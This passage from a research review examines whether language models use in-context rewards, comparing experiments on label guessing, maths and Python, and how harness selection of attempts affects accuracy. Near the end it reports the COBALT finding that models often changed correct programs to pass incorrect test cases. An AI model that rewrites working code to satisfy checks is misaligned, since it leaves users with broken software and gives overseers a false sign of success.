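This shows that the reward reaches many parts of the network, but not that it affects the model's output. The individual effects may also be tiny. With 500 measurements per head, a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant, even though the reward then accounts for less than 1% of the variation in attention. A different numeral might shift attention slightly even if the model didn't represent it as a reward.

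Monea and colleagues tested false rewards in the task of guessing the right label for a customer's message. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the Stochastic method, which shows the model a random tenth of its earlier guesses:

| Verdicts on the earlier guesses | Banking77 (77 labels) | CLINC150 (150 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, no guesses yet | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| None | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| All flipped | 28.2% | 44.8% |
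| 10% flipped | 39.4% | 58.6% |
| All correct | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| All correct, and only right guesses shown | 66.0% | 81.4% |

Correct verdicts raised accuracy by 15 and 19 points compared with no verdicts, so the model clearly used them here. Flipping 10% of them lowered accuracy by 6 points on Banking77 and did not lower it on CLINC150. But the results support part of Kwon and colleagues' argument. Under flipped verdicts, a model that maximized reward would have learned to give wrong labels, yet accuracy rose well above its starting point on both tasks.

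Jiang and colleagues also tested false rewards with TR-ICRL, which normally tells Qwen2.5-7B whether its practice answers agree with the majority. They replaced this feedback with spurious rewards, but don't say exactly how they generated them. With the real estimates, accuracy stayed between 70% and 71.5%, apparently on MATH-500. With spurious rewards, it was usually below 69%, though it briefly caught up once. The gap was larger on the medical questions.

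Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that correct rewards are critical. But the model scored only about 61% without the method, so most of the gain remained even when the rewards were spurious. They suggest that the model keeps its correct answers to easy questions whatever the verdict, and that it usually gets hard questions wrong, so telling it so is usually accurate. The practice and the final majority vote could also account for much of the gain, since both stayed in place.

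### What could explain the different results?

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Model | Earlier attempts in the context | What correct rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, Python problems | Qwen3.5-9B | Up to 10 | 0.5 to 3.7 points over random or missing rewards, not significant |
| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 to 10 practice answers | About 2 points over spurious rewards |
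| Monea and colleagues, customer messages | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to about 1,000 | 15 to 19 points over missing rewards |
| Song and colleagues, unseen abstracts | GPT-4.1 mini | Up to about 200 | Unknown, but the score rose well above that of 1,024 independent attempts |

The most plausible explanation is that rewards matter when the model can't evaluate its attempts without them. A model that is good at Python can often identify which of ten programs is correct, so a score adds little information. But a bank customer's message doesn't show which of 77 hidden labels the bank uses, and a title doesn't reveal the wording of an abstract.

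This explanation fits Monea and colleagues' finding that models learned meaningless labels only when they were given rewards. Kwon and colleagues also suspect that a score can't easily override a model's own preference about which attempt to imitate.

Model size may also matter. Larger models were much better at following flipped labels, and in the bandit tests by Schmied and colleagues, they copied frequent actions less. Kwon and colleagues tested open models with 4 to 9 billion weights and three mid-sized commercial ones, and they say models above 100 billion weights remain untested. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model that learned from verdicts on customer messages has only 8 billion weights.

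A longer history gives the model more rewards to compare. Song and colleagues saw performance drop when they kept only the last three attempts in the context. With ten attempts at a problem, several of which may have the same score, the model may have little to learn from the numbers.

The instructions also differed. The prompt in the Python experiments explained that the numbers were success rates but never told the model to aim for a higher one, whereas Song and colleagues' prompt did. However, Kwon and colleagues' ScienceWorld prompt also told the model to imitate attempts with high returns and avoid repeating those with low ones, and the reward still made no clear difference. That prompt required an action without an explanation, so the model couldn't reason about the scores in writing first.

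Researchers could separate these explanations by running the abstract-writing task with true, random, flipped and missing rewards on both a small model and a current large one. If true rewards gave no advantage even for the large model, the case for imitation would be much stronger.

### When a better estimate is worth having

If a model barely uses the scores it reads, making them more accurate while the attempts stay the same won't help much. But a harness can also use the estimated scores to choose which attempts the model sees, and their accuracy then matters more because the model imitates those attempts.

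Suppose a model's attempts are right 30% of the time, and it ignores all scores and simply copies one of the attempts in its context at random. If the harness shows it everything, the next attempt will be right 30% of the time. Now suppose the harness shows only the attempts that an estimator approves, and the estimator approves 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The share of right attempts in the context is then

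(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63,

so the next attempt will be right 63% of the time. An estimator that approves attempts at random leaves the share at 30%. One that approves 40% of the right attempts and 60% of the wrong ones lowers it to 22%.

Experiments also support selecting which attempts to show the model. In the customer message task, removing the wrong guesses helped, even though each was already correctly marked as wrong. Kwon and colleagues found that showing the attempts with the highest rewards worked better than showing those with the lowest.

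*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar effect over a much longer period. A driving agent that stored all its past decisions, or selected them only coarsely, fell further and further behind a version whose memory contained no errors. With strict selection, the agent started out behind the error-free version but overtook it after about 2,000 decisions.

The harness could also use its estimates to order the attempts. Kwon and colleagues found that placing the best attempt last had a large effect on how often the model copied it, which suggests that ordering could be an easy improvement, but they didn't measure whether the model's programs got better.

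Another option is to turn the estimate into advice. In *optimize_anything* (2026), a language model repeatedly improves a text, such as a prompt, using an evaluator's scores. When the evaluator scored each aspect of the result separately, the model could see what to fix, and the system took about 100 attempts to reach a validation score of 0.80. It took about 600 with just the overall score, which could only show that something had changed. The final test score was also higher with separate scores, at 86.3 compared with 82.5.

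Incorrect feedback can do more harm when it is more specific. *COBALT* (2026) tested this by giving models incorrect test cases for their programs, and even the latest models often changed correct programs to pass them. A model may ignore an incorrect score for its program, but a failed test also shows the output the program is supposed to produce.
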